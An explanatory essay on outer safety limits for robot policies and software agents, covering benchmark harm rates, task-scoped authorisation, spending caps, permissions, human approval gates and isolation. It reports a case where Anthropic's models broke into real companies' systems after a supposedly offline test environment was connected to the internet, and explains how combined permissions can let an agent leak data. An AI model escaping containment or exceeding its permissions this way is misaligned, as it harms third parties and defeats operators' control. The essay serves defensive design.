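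The eight VLAs in the study almost never refrained from harmful actions. The released version of $\pi_{0.5}$, from Physical Intelligence, caused harm in only 19.0% of the dangerous episodes, mostly because it couldn't complete the tasks in the others. After the researchers trained it on harmless demonstrations with the same kinds of objects, it completed more of the safe tasks, and its harm rate rose to 34.6%. A version that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9%. If a robot that learns on the job has been safe because it was clumsy, practice will make it more dangerous, even if every example it practises on is harmless.

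The test is one of the most thorough available, but it cannot cover spilled coffee, mixed chemicals, chemical burns or gas leaks because its simulator does not model liquids, heat or breakage. It counts harm as objects reaching a dangerous arrangement.

### Rules and permissions for one task

A shield against harms that have no measured limit would need a rule for each hazard. Programmers can write such rules in formal logic and have a separate program block any action that breaks one. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes this method as effective against explicit hazards but not against those that develop during an ordinary task. For example, if a robot finishes cooking and leaves the burner on, blocking its next action does not turn the burner off.

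The other option is to restrict what people may ask for. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that the ISO robot standards cover physical behaviour but not whether a robot recognises when it should decline. Their example is a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot should refuse, call a nurse and record the request. They propose that each authorisation should cover one robot, one class of task and one site, so a robot authorised to deliver meals would need separate authorisation to deliver medicine. ISO 10218 treats an application in a similar way.

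ARC also ties a robot's autonomy to how it learns. A robot with a frozen policy, or one whose updates somebody checks first, could have the most autonomy. One that learns on site would have less, and one that learns from a whole fleet would need supervision unless each site approved its updates. This order is sensible because it matches how quickly old test results go out of date.

The evidence for the scheme is weaker. Eide and Holt write that leading models fail cases like the insulin request more than 30% of the time on ASIMOV. That figure comes from ASIMOV's images about payloads and grippers, which don't test whether a model understands who may give out medicine. Their example threshold for working with less supervision is also low. It requires at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A robot could meet it with one intervention in 400 hours and still have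 a true rate almost five times the permitted one, at 95% confidence. Eide and Holt present these numbers as proposals to revise. Their company, Wybe Labs, developed two of the scheme's three layers.

### Fences and speed limits for software agents

Software agents show this problem more clearly, because almost none of the harm they can do is physical. Their operators use limits similar to those placed on robots. Permissions determine which files and services an agent can reach, much as a gripper determines what an arm can lift. A spending cap works like a force limit, and an isolated environment with no outside connection works like a fence. All of these limits can remain effective regardless of what the agent decides to do.

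A spending cap is the closest match to the measured limits in robot safety standards, because money is measurable and a small loss is tolerable. But it limits only losses that pass through the payment system, so it would not stop an agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Permissions cover more, though permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read customer records and send e-mail can leak the records without exceeding either permission.

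Separation monitoring has no good equivalent, because nothing measurable shrinks as the danger approaches, as the distance to a robot does. An agent with permission to delete a database is always one command away from doing so. The harm also has no maximum speed. If everyone who receives a leaked file forwards it to three new people within the hour, 59,049 people receive it in the tenth hour.

Operators can create something like a separation distance by requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action. The requirement should come from outside the agent, because agents are poor at deciding when to ask. In *HiL Bench*, a test of software agents by the company Scale AI, models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information they needed, but 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask a person.

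Isolation is the safeguard that depends least on the agent's judgement, provided the environment is really isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems because an environment that was supposed to be offline had been connected to the internet by mistake. A robot's safety gate can fail in a similar way if somebody leaves its switch disconnected, but a worker can check it by opening the gate and seeing whether the robot stops. Operators of software agents could do the equivalent before every run, with a simple program that tries to reach the internet from inside the environment and cancels the run if it succeeds.

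### The case for imperfect limits

Outer limits are still useful even though they don't cover every harm, because they work even when the model's judgement fails. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, although it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers. Removing knives and medicines from a robot's cell takes little effort and leaves fewer cases for the model to get right.

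Limits also reduce the cost of the mistakes that remain. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a day, 1% of them are mistakes, and no purchase can exceed $50. The mistakes then cost at most $100 a day on average, whatever their cause.

The main danger is that people respond to a limit by taking more risk. If the company is reassured by the cap on each purchase and lets the agent make 2,000 purchases a day, the mistakes can cost $1,000 even though every purchase is within the cap. A cap on total daily spending would prevent that, just as a robot's integrator has to limit the frequency of contact as well as its force.
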